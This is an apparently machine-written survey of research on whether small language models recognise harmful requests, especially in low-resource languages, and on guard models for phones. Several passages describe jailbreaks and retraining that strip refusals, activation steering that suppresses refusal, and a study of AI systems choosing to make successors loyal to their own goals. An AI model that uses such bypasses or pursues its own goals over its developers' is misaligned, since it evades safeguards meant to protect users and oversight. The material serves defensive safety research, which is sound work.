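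In *The Hidden Space of Safety*, Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) compared toxic and non-toxic sentences in English, Hindi, Chinese and German, using seven models with 7 to 14 billion weights. For most of the models, they made the comparison both before and after the training that teaches a model which answers people prefer. In Llama 2 7B, this training raised the share of variation that lies between the toxic and non-toxic groups by 60 percentage points in English, but only by 27 in German, 20 in Hindi and 10 in Chinese.

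A harder test in the same study paired each toxic sentence with a lightly edited non-toxic version, often differing by only one or two tokens. The toxic and non-toxic sentences remained separate in English but showed no clear separation in Hindi. This result is the best evidence for the rival explanation, because the edited sentences are close to contrast cases, unlike the prompts in the other two studies. However, none of the four languages is low-resource, and the experiment did not measure refusals.

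It is also unclear whether Verma and Bharadwaj measured recognition. Before preference training, the difference between toxic and non-toxic text accounted for less than 1% of the variation in Llama 2's English activations. But the model had already been trained on a great deal of English and could presumably distinguish abusive text from polite text, so the separation that appeared after preference training may reflect a readiness to refuse more than any new ability to recognize harm.

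Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They took their measurements where refusal begins, which they describe as "downstream" of identifying the harm, so poor separation there does not rule out good recognition earlier in the model. Researchers disagree about where this recognition would occur. Aziz and colleagues got their scores from middle layers, but *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), which covers three models and eight languages, found that harm-related signals in Qwen and Gemma peak only in late layers.

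Some researchers still support the overlap explanation. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* attributes failures in low-resource languages to harmful prompts that lie too close to harmless ones. Both sides agree that harmful prompts in these languages move toward the harmless ones, but they disagree about whether enough of the ranking remains for a new cutoff to fix the problem. Aziz and colleagues found that enough remains in most of the languages they tested, but they accept that some models may have to learn better representations where the separation is weak.

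### Separate representations of harm and refusal

The two camps also disagree about what to call the thing they measure. Aziz and colleagues derive their harmfulness direction in almost the same way that Wang, Wang and colleagues derive their refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues warn that researchers often assume a refusal direction also represents harmfulness. By steering models along each direction, as described earlier, they showed that the two are separate.

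Zhao and colleagues also found cases, without any such steering, in which a model's internal judgment of harm does not match whether it refuses. They report that some jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal signal while leaving the judgment of harm unchanged. Training a model to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on that judgment. In both cases the model recognizes the harm and answers anyway, as the second view describes. A model can also internally judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it.

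In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and two larger Qwen2.5 models. Disabling a tiny set of weights made the models much less able to write harmful content, but they could still detect harmful requests and explain the danger. Recognizing, explaining, refusing and producing harm relied on largely different weights. The split between harmful writing and ordinary abilities was sharper in larger models, so it may be weaker in a model small enough to run on a phone.

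If recognition and refusal are separate, developers may be able to link them more closely. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that links the recognition and refusal directions, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability.

### Asking the model directly

Activations are indirect evidence, so it helps to compare how a model rates a request with how it answers it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Prefix Probing*, using harmful prompts from an OpenAI moderation dataset. They asked the model whether each prompt was unsafe, let it answer the prompt normally, and had an automated judge rate the answer. In about 5% of cases, the model flagged the prompt and then gave a harmful answer. Their examples are Qwen3 8B and the much larger Qwen2.5 72B.

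That 5% is a share of all harmful prompts, so it doesn't measure what proportion of the harmful answers came after the model recognized the harm. Han and colleagues found much higher rates, 18% to 33%, for three small models, but they counted any answer to a recognized harmful request, and their requests came as speech with video.

Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, found that how often models recognize a harm but still help with it depends heavily on the kind of harm. He tested five models with 12 to 70 billion weights, stored at 4 bits per weight, on 20 scenarios in each of seven domains. One version of each scenario asked the model to identify and analyze the harm, and the other asked for help in committing it. The table shows how often a model clearly identified the harm in the first version and gave substantial guidance in the second.

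| Domain | Identified the harm, gave guidance anyway |
|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 4% |
| Corruption | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 14% |
| Election manipulation | 14% |
| Labor abuses | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 53% |
| Surveillance | 79% |

The smallest model, Mistral Nemo 12B, gave guidance on every surveillance request but on only 27% of trafficking requests. Bugaud notes that the domains where models gave guidance less often tend to have dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies, while scientific fraud and surveillance often do not. He also found that models helped more when a request presented the harm as an engineering problem. Either pattern could explain why a model refuses to help with one harm it recognizes but helps with another, though he identified both after seeing the results.

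The results support the second view less strongly than they appear to, because the first version of each scenario revealed that there was a harm to find. A model that can explain why a surveillance system violates civil liberties when asked to look for violations may not notice the problem when asked to design the system. To rule this out, a researcher would have to measure recognition while the model processes the request for help. Agents that state a hazard and then continue anyway provide more direct evidence, because they identify the danger during the task.

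All of Bugaud's models are also too large for a phone. In Han and colleagues' test, the model with 3 billion weights failed mainly because it did not recognize the harm. Failure to act on recognized harm may therefore explain fewer failures in models that fit on a phone than in models with 7 billion weights or more. Measurements of danger recognition in Qwen3 and Gemma include smaller models, but they cover only English.

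### Does the model use the signal?

The main objection to the evidence from activations is that a classifier can find information that the model never uses. In *Prefix Probing*, for example, Yang and colleagues detect harmful prompts by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to refusing and agreeing openings. With openings they wrote by hand, the AUC for Qwen3 8B was 0.30, worse than guessing. An automated search for better openings raised it to 0.84. Some of the openings it selected were nonsense, such as "Câm" followed by "Okay". The information was in the model, but Qwen3 would be unlikely to start an answer with those words.

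Aziz and colleagues' interventions answer part of this objection, because changing a pattern that merely accompanied harm would not have affected refusals. When they weakened the harmfulness direction, refusals of harmful prompts in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. Refusal in those languages therefore depends on the direction, or on something closely tied to it. Adding the direction raised refusals in low-resource languages, so it affects refusal there too.

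The interventions don't show that the unmodified model uses the signal well in low-resource languages, but this is consistent with the second view, which holds that it doesn't. A more serious doubt is whether the signal represents harm at all. The harmful prompts came from collections of malicious requests and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, so the two groups differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harm. A direction that mixed all three would still rank the prompts well, and pushing along it could still produce refusals. *False Sense of Security* found that similar classifiers had mostly learned phrasing and trigger words, so the AUC of 0.85 would probably be lower on contrast cases.

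The researchers checked part of this with IndoSafety, a benchmark in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. Native speakers wrote or edited its prompts, which cover local concerns such as separatism, religious tension and supernatural claims. With one harmful and one harmless example per language, the best classifiers had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts) of 0.89 for Qwen, 0.90 for Gemma and 0.71 for Llama. They did worst on prompts about information hazards, such as leaks of private data, which tend to contain fewer telltale words than requests about weapons. But the harmless prompts were again everyday instructions, so the classifiers could still have relied on topic.

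This evidence doesn't show how models handle a word like "sinkie". Translating an English request for bomb instructions into Sinhala tests whether a model can recognize a familiar harm in another language, but a local insult may have no English equivalent for the model to draw on.

### The prompts that stayed unrefused

Even with the repair, the models did not refuse many harmful prompts in low-resource languages. The researchers divided these prompts into those their classifier missed and those it detected but the model still did not refuse after the push.

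| | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts still unrefused | 37.3% | 9.2% | 52.0% |
| Of these, missed by the classifier | 32.2% | 93.7% | 49.7% |
| Of these, caught but not refused | 67.8% | 6.3% | 50.3% |

Nearly all of Gemma's few remaining failures are failures of recognition, at least as this classifier measures it, so a better classifier or cutoff could fix most of them. Two thirds of Qwen's remaining failures, however, are on prompts the classifier caught. In Amharic, the classifier caught 83.6% of the harmful prompts for Qwen, but the push failed on more than half of all the harmful prompts. Similarly, the classifiers missed only about 3% of IndoSafety's region-specific prompts, yet after a push Qwen did not refuse 39% of them and Llama did not refuse 50%.

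One reason may be that refusal depends on more than one direction. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* that several directions jointly control refusal in Llama 3 8B, so pushing along only one may not be enough.

Another possibility is that some of these answers were too garbled or irrelevant to help anyone do harm. Aziz and colleagues told their judge to count such answers as non-refusals unless they clearly declined the request. Before the repair, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts in Amharic and 5.4% of harmless ones, as one would expect if it could barely follow the language.

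## The view that a model's ignorance keeps it safe

The third view is that a model that lacks the knowledge to carry out a harmful request does little damage by agreeing to it, whether or not it recognizes the harm. This view builds on cases like Qwen's possibly garbled answers in Amharic.

The view is strongest when someone sets out to misuse a model. Anyone can download an open model and retrain it to stop refusing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that most existing safeguards fail within a few hundred training steps. A jailbreak may get past a refusal without retraining. Neither method can extract information the model never learned.

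### Removing dangerous text from the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested how durable such ignorance is. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and the others on text from which the researchers had removed material related to biological weapons. To find this material, they had a larger model extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on risky biology, then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. A strong filter removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the main training set. A weak filter did the same, except that in the last stage of training a classifier restored the flagged documents it classified as harmless.

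The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is close to bioweapons work but harmless in itself. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Training text | All questions | Questions that are hard to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% |

The right-hand column is more informative because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full test. That column leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the strongly filtered one about 10, so the filter removed roughly half of the measurable knowledge. In a harder version of the test, where the models rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance.

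The ignorance was also hard to reverse. The researchers retrained the models on 24,453 papers about the forbidden topics, for up to 10,000 steps, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with earlier safeguards. Retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, another method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material, but it gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. They think assembling good training material would be harder than running the retraining, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

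These models had no chat training and the experiment did not involve refusals, so it shows a form of safety that doesn't require the model to recognize harm or refuse requests. But a filter still had to identify harmful documents before training began, and in the researchers' own checks, 42% to 56% of the documents the word list flagged were harmless. The models' scores on general knowledge barely changed.

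### Safety scores that reward incomprehension

O'Brien and colleagues chose what their models would not know, but most small models are ignorant by accident, and their confusion may pass for good behavior on a safety test.

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the URL of a web page that would help with it. A model could decline to fetch the page, or fetch it and then answer. The table shows what four of the smaller models did with English and Swahili requests when the page was in English.

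| Model | Fetched the page: English | Swahili | Harmful answers after fetching: English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 98.0% | 40.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 72.3% | 95.6% | 76.6% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 96.3% | 63.3% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40.2% | 68.9% | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Not understanding Swahili made only one of the four models safer overall. Judged only by their answers, the two 3-billion-weight models seem safer in Swahili, but both fetched the harmful page far more often. Multiplying the two rates gives the approximate share of all requests that ended in a harmful answer. That share fell from 26% to 11% for Llama 3.2 3B, stayed at about 55% for Qwen2.5 3B, and rose by more than 20 points for the two larger models.

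To find out whether the models understood the requests, Nawal and colleagues asked them to summarize each harmful goal in English. The four models succeeded on 99.2% of the English requests, but on only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language. The researchers then compared the answers to each translated request with the answers to its English version, excluding requests about copyright. When the models had understood the translation, the share of harmful answers rose from 67.9% in English to 71.0%. It fell from 63.8% to 53.7% when they had not. The apparent gain in safety therefore came from requests that the models did not understand. More than half of the answers to those requests were still harmful, presumably because a model could repeat what the English page said without understanding what the user wanted.

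In a separate test, the request was in English but the page was in another language, and the models had to answer in that language. An automated judge sorted 200 of the small models' non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi. It classed 40.0% as genuine refusals and 51.5% as either language deflections, in which the model declined because of trouble with the language, or failures to produce a usable answer. In Igbo and Swahili, refusals made up 17.9% and the other two categories 79.2%. Among models with 27 billion weights or more, refusals made up at least 70% in every language. No human checked the judge's labels, and some vague answers may have been deliberately unhelpful. If those don't count as failures, the Chinese and Hindi figure drops from 51.5% to 34.5%, so confusion would still account for about a third of the non-harmful answers.

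A model can also look safe because it fails to understand a harmful request conveyed through pictures. In *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 2,676 puzzles in which the harmful request emerges only when the model combines two to four images with a neutral-sounding question. LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion weights designed for single images, gave harmful answers to 46.5% of them, compared with 74.2% for Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 87.6% for the 9-billion-weight GLM-4.1V. LLaVA-1.5 looks the safest, but only 1.8% of its harmless answers were refusals that identified the harm. Nearly half were misunderstandings, and most of the rest were evasive.

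Chen and colleagues also compared two models with versions that had extra training in reasoning. In Kimi-VL, misunderstandings fell from 21.3% to 10.1% of the harmless answers, while harmful answers rose from 74.7% to 78.2% of all answers. A pair with 38 billion weights showed a similar change. But OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.1 gave harmful answers to only 15.3% of the puzzles, and 87.1% of its harmless answers were proper refusals, so the trend does not continue indefinitely.

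Models seem to learn to solve the puzzle before they learn to notice what it is for. The test may exaggerate this pattern, however, because the researchers revised each puzzle until Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave a harmful answer. That makes the test hardest for models of about that ability, and both weaker and stronger models may score better. Still, a developer who relies on a model's misunderstanding for safety could lose that safety with the next, more capable version.

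### What filtering does to recognition

A model learns to recognize abuse, as well as produce it, from examples in its training data. Removing insults and slurs could therefore make it worse at recognizing hate speech, even if removing text about bioweapons makes it safer.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this tradeoff in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each on differently filtered text. For the toxicity filters, they scored each document with Perspective API and removed those above a cutoff. The strictest cutoff left 61% of a large web collection. They then measured how often each model produced toxic text. They also trained every model on the same labeled examples and measured how well it could identify toxic statements.

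The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text. A model trained without the *least* toxic documents was the best at identifying it on every test set. All the models practiced the identification task on the same examples, but this did not make up for what the filter had removed. A related experiment, in which the researchers removed whole sources, suggests that the losses may be modest. Removing books, which contain a lot of strong language, lowered accuracy on the hardest test set from 84.1% to 82.6%.

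Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether training a model on toxic text would make it easier to detoxify afterwards. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with 1 billion weights, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus between 0% and 25% from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text detected toxicity better, and classifiers trained on their activations separated toxic from harmless text slightly more accurately.

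The researchers then steered the models by shifting activations away from the toxic direction in 30 attention heads (components that pass information between words). The table shows how toxic the models' output was, from 0 to 100, and their error in predicting ordinary text, which rises when steering damages general ability.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
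| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and it lost much less of its general ability. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity but considerably damaged general ability. Direct preference optimization also worked better after exposure to 4chan, with toxicity of 27.5 against 38.9 for the clean model. With ordinary fine-tuning, the improvement was less than two points. Steering became less effective again when 4chan text made up more than about 10% of the training data.

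Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some of their directions overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length one, the researchers define its entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

An entanglement value of 0 means that a developer can push against a concept without disturbing any other, and a value of 1 means that the concept shares a direction with another. In a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. The same may be true of toxicity in a real model, so that if the model has seldom seen toxic text, pushing against toxicity also pushes against unrelated concepts.

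O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked for bioweapons because it can suppress precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents. A propensity, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, requires no rare facts. This distinction fits both sets of results, but they offer it as a hypothesis.

Later work suggests that filtering can also affect propensities, but less than good examples do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights and asked them to choose between good and bad actions for an AI assistant, such as making its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Removing text about AI lowered this to 31%, while adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered it to 9%. Another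 model, trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI, at first did worse than the ordinary model but did better after both received the same safety training. Tice and colleagues connect this result to the finding about 4chan, since early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

### When the user supplies the harmful content

The bioweapons experiment concerns one kind of harm, in which the model would have to supply dangerous knowledge the user lacks. Ignorance protects against that kind of harm, but not against the kind in which users bring their own harmful material and want the model to work on it.

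O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about risky biology and put a paper abstract containing the answer in each prompt. Their models, trained on filtered data, answered well. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstract, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both supplied the abstract and retrained the model. They defend the ignorance view by pointing out that a person who can already find such documents gains little from a model that repeats them. This argument is weaker for someone who can't read the document's language or wants a more persuasive version of it.

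In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) combined 1,357 harmful texts, on subjects such as hate, self-harm and graphic violence, with nine everyday tasks and gave the resulting requests to nine models. On average, the models produced harmful output for 51.2% of requests to translate the text, 40.0% of requests to summarize it and 31.9% of requests to polish it. They did so for 7.1% of requests to write new posts on the same topic, a task that draws mainly on the model's own knowledge.

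A model with enough language ability can translate a text about weapons or extremism without expertise in either. Subject knowledge also cannot explain the differences between models. Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B are nearly the same size, but averaged over all nine tasks, Llama 3 8B gave harmful responses 4.3% of the time and Vicuna 7B 43.2%.

Many of the models could recognize the harm when prompted. Chu and colleagues told the models to check each of 94 hateful texts for safety before translating it. Harmful translations fell below 5% for all four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and from 100% to 27.7% for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models acted in line with their own safety verdicts in at least 93.5% of cases. The researchers conclude that models can tell harmful content from harmless content but don't always use this ability. That goes a little too far, because all 94 texts were hateful,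 so the test could not show whether the models would also flag harmless texts.

Some of these translations may also be harmless. Chu and colleagues cite a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, but a content moderator or a historian may need an accurate translation of hate speech. Distinguishing such uses from harmful ones requires more knowledge about the text and the user.

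Ignorance also doesn't prevent harm in the case of the welcome message with "sinkie" in every line, because the user supplies the insult. A model that doesn't know the word can still write the message, but it can't recognize the insult and refuse for that reason.

### When the model has to give a warning

Sometimes the user means no harm and is the one in danger. Someone who asks how to remove limescale from a toilet that already has bleach in it needs a warning that an acidic descaler would release chlorine gas. A model that doesn't know this may give ordinary cleaning instructions, and a safety test containing only malicious requests would not reveal the problem.

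Filtering could make such failures more common, because texts that describe a danger often explain how to avoid it. The word list that O'Brien and colleagues used to find bioweapons material includes "inactivated vaccine" and the Latin name of a mosquito that spreads dengue. Their general-knowledge tests suggest that the models lost little other knowledge, but none of those tests measured whether a model would warn a user about a danger.

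## The view that a separate detector can do the recognizing

On the fourth view, the answering model doesn't need to know about a harm or be inclined to refuse it, as long as something else checks each request and each answer. For example, a model that doesn't know about chlorine gas can't warn anyone about it, but a second model might catch the mistake.

A developer can train a separate detector on a million labeled examples, and update it when a new slur appears, without changing how the answering model writes. The same detector works with any answering model, including one that no longer refuses harmful requests because of careless fine-tuning or deliberate tampering.

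### A request's path through a guard model

The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights. Suppose an app receives the request for a welcome message with "sinkie" in every line and checks it with one of these models. The app first puts the request into a template that lists nine categories of harm and tells the guard to classify the user's latest message. The guard, which is also a language model, generates a verdict of safe, unsafe or controversial, plus a category, which for insults is "unethical acts". If the verdict is "unsafe", the app declines and the answering model never receives the request. Otherwise the answering model writes the message, and the guard classifies the request and the answer together before the user sees anything.

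"Controversial" covers content that some policies allow and others forbid. An app blocks this content in strict mode and allows it in loose mode.

The guard can stop this message only if it has learned the word "sinkie". Checking the answer doesn't help, because the answer contains the same word. Checking answers should be more useful when an innocent question gets a dangerous answer, such as cleaning instructions that lead to chlorine gas. But *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, found that even the best guard was weak at detecting harmful answers to safe requests. When the request and answer were both harmful, it labeled both safe 25% of the time. It was also more likely to flag an answer to a harmful request, even if the answer was safe.

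The Qwen team trained its guards on 1.19 million examples, many of them written and labeled by other Qwen models. The examples included pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so the guards would not learn to flag a request for its phrasing alone.

### Scores on standard tests

Researchers usually grade guards by F1, which combines two rates. Precision (P) is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and recall (R) is the share of harmful cases that the guard flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either rate is low:

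F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A guard that flags 85 of 100 harmful prompts and 15 of 100 harmless ones has precision and recall of both 0.85, so its F1 is also 0.85, usually written as 85. A guard that flags all 200 prompts has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 67 even though its selectivity is zero.

Yang and colleagues ran the Qwen3Guard models in strict mode on five collections of prompts.

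| Collection | Contents | F1 at 0.6B | F1 at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHI | 768 harmful and harmless instructions that look alike | 98.1 | 98.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 texts, including sexual content, hate and violence | 66.1 | 68.6 |
| Aegis | 1,199 cases from a range of risk categories | 88.5 | 88.2 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 1,964 cases from a range of risk categories | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 prompts, including many jailbreaks | 88.4 | 89.7 |
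| Average | | 84.5 | 85.6 |

A guard 13 times larger scores only about one point higher. The smaller guard is therefore well suited to a phone, where it would take about 0.3 GB at 4 bits per weight.

The choice of policy affects scores on these tests far more than model size does. In the Qwen team's own results, switching the 0.6-billion-weight guard from strict to loose mode raised its F1 on OpenAI Moderation from 66.5 to 77.6 and lowered it on Aegis from 90.8 to 76.9. The two collections use different definitions of harmful, so part of the apparent error is disagreement about the rules, which a larger guard can't fix.

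A guard's size matters more in languages other than English. On RTP-LX, a set of prompts in 40 languages, the 0.6-billion-weight guard scored 90.2 in English and the 8-billion-weight one scored 92.1. Averaged over all the languages, the scores were 74.8 and 85.0. We would expect this if a small guard, like any small model, has the capacity to learn the common harms but not the rarer ones.

Detectors may also score well on public collections partly because they were trained on similar prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the largest Qwen3Guard model's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 newly written ones.

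### Guards built for phones

*LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard that Meta built for phones. The researchers started from Llama 3.2 1B, which takes about 2.8 GB on a phone at 16 bits per weight. They removed 4 of its 16 layers, choosing those that changed their input least, and narrowed the rest. They also cut the weights to 4 bits, training the model with the rounding in place so that it could adapt. A Llama model normally picks each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, but a guard needs only 20 of them, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the category numbers, so the researchers deleted the rest of the output layer. Distillation, in which they trained the guard to match the output probabilities of an 8-billion-weight Llama Guard, raised F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

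The finished guard takes 440 MB. On a Motorola Razr, it produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and at least 30 tokens a second after that. A verdict is a few tokens long, so nearly all of the wait is for the first token.

The table covers four of the nine languages Meta tested. It gives each guard's F1 score and, after the slash, the share of harmless cases the guard flagged.

| Language | 8B guard | 1B guard | Compressed 1B guard |
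|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.9 / 4.0% | 89.9 / 9.0% | 90.4 / 8.4% |
| German | 87.7 / 3.2% | 85.1 / 6.0% | 84.7 / 13.5% |
| Hindi | 87.1 / 5.0% | 81.5 / 8.8% | 78.2 / 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 89.0 / 3.4% | 81.9 / 9.9% | 82.5 / 13.0% |

Compression did not worsen the guard's performance in English. In six of the eight other languages, the compressed guard raised more false alarms than the uncompressed one, and in German it raised more than twice as many. The test was Meta's own and probably overstates how well all three guards perform, since the 8-billion-weight Llama Guard 3 averaged only 78.9 on the five collections that Yang and colleagues used. Fedorov and colleagues themselves recommend the 8-billion-weight guard where possible, and warn that the small one may do badly on judgments that need common sense or up-to-date facts.

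In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Mondal and colleagues (2025) made a far smaller filter, with about 15 million weights. For each of 61 kinds of harm, they asked GPT-4o to write 20 prompts that it could answer and 20 that it could not. They trained ELECTRA, a compact text classifier, to tell the two groups apart. It classified 97.75% of its test prompts correctly and took about 135 milliseconds per prompt on three phones. Phi-2, which has 2.8 billion weights, answered 86% of 50 blatantly harmful requests without the filter and 12% with it.

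These results are weaker evidence of recognition than they seem. Nakka and colleagues also report a filtering accuracy of 94% on outside data, but every prompt in that test was harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. On the GPT-4o prompts, a classifier that averages word vectors, and so ignores word order, reached 94.7%, so vocabulary alone is evidently enough to sort most of them. The labels are also GPT-4o's predictions of what it would refuse, so the filter learned GPT-4o's idea of harm, including its mistakes.

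### Reading the answering model instead

Another kind of detector reuses the answering model's own computation. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a classifier with 12.6 million weights on the last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B. It took under a millisecond per prompt and had an F1 of 82.7 on the BeaverTails dataset and 83.5 on Aegis 2.0. WildGuard, a separate guard model with 7 billion weights, scores 84.4 on BeaverTails and 81.9 on Aegis 2.0.

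The comparison favors the classifier because Khatri and colleagues trained and tested it on examples from the same collections. Wang and colleagues, who showed how badly such classifiers can do on unfamiliar collections, also found that theirs flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, recovered some of the lost accuracy by appending a short instruction to the input before reading the model's activations. The instruction told the model to label the input as malicious or benign. They tested classifiers for three models of 8 to 12 billion weights, each time on a collection left out of training, and the instruction raised the average AUC by up to about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the model to label the input "A" or "B", with no mention of harm, worked about as well, so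 David and Fomin don't claim that their classifiers detect harmfulness itself.

Yang and colleagues read the model's likely opening words. They score each prompt x by the average log-probability per token of a set of refusing openings minus that of a set of agreeing ones:

s(x) = ℓ_refuse(x) − ℓ_agree(x)

The app flags the prompt if s(x) exceeds a cutoff. The model has already processed the prompt to answer it, so scoring the openings added only 3 to 6 milliseconds for models of 7 or 8 billion weights, though this was on server hardware. With openings chosen by automated search, the method averaged an F1 of 82.6 on Llama 3.1 8B, close to the 82.9 from asking that model directly whether each prompt was harmful. On Qwen3 8B, it scored 79.3, compared with 85.0 for asking. Yang and colleagues treat the score from asking as a ceiling, since their method can only draw on judgments the answering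 model can make.

That limit is the main weakness of both methods. A model that interprets "sinkie" as a nickname is unlikely to open with "I'm sorry". Its activations may still carry some trace of which word the user typed, however, so a classifier trained on activations from labeled examples of "sinkie" could learn to flag it. Without such examples, the classifier depends on whatever the model associates with the word.

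A separate guard doesn't necessarily share these gaps. Foo and Khoo's moderation tool for Singlish can flag insults that the answering model never learned, because the tool was trained on different data. Activation classifiers are better suited to the failures that Aziz and colleagues describe, in which a model recognizes a harmful request in Swahili but answers it anyway. The classifier can detect that recognition in the model's activations and act on it when the model doesn't.

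### What a detector costs on a phone

A 3-billion-weight model takes 1.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, and running Meta's compressed guard alongside it adds almost 30% to that. LiteLMGuard or a classifier on activations would need around 30 MB even at 16 bits per weight. But *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out that an activation classifier works with only one answering model, so a developer who replaces the model has to train a new classifier.

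Delay is a bigger problem than memory. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) notes that current guards, with 1 to 9 billion weights, take seconds on an ordinary processor. If Meta's guard takes 2.5 seconds to check a request and another 2.5 to check the answer, the user waits 5 seconds longer. The app also can't display the answer as the model writes it, unless the guard classifies each token as it appears, as one version of Qwen3Guard does. The wait is similar for agents that operate a phone's apps. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) reports a median of 4.7 seconds for a 4-bit guard on a recent high-end phone chip, slightly less than the 5.1 seconds for a large model in the cloud. The guard also has to keep a running record of the task, because a phone can't hold the full history in memory and the evidence of harm may be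 many steps back.

Battery use is harder to judge because neither Fedorov and colleagues nor Nakka and colleagues measured it. The arithmetic needed to process a token grows roughly with the number of weights, so a 1.1-billion-weight guard does a bit more than a third as much per token as a 3-billion-weight answering model. If the guard checks the answer separately from the request, it also has to process the request twice.

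Users would probably notice false alarms most. The guards in *PGuard* (2026) flagged 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries from real traffic, and both Qwen3Guard versions in the comparison flagged more. At a 4% false alarm rate, someone who sends 25 harmless requests a day would have an average of one blocked each day. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and the guard catches 85% of those, it blocks about 47 harmless requests for every harmful one.

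A cutoff chosen on one group of users may not suit another. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), cutoffs that flagged 1% of harmless prompts from one collection of real chats flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from another.

A developer can avoid running the guard on the phone by using it only during training. The Qwen team did this with Qwen3 4B, rewarding answers that the team's guard classified as safe. With safety as the only reward, the model learned to refuse 96.6% of a test set made up mostly of harmful prompts. When the reward also favored helpfulness and penalized refusals, the model refused only 5.3%. The share of its answers rated safe still rose, from 64.7% to 98.1% according to WildGuard and from 47.5% to 86.5% according to a large Qwen model. But nothing then checks the finished model's answers on the phone, so the model has to recognize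 harm itself.

### Errors that two detectors share

A guard adds protection only when it catches harmful requests that the model would have answered. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and a guard misses 15 of the same 100. If the two failures are unrelated, about 3 requests get past both. If the model answers every request the guard misses, 15 get past both, and the guard stops only 5 of the 20 harmful answers.

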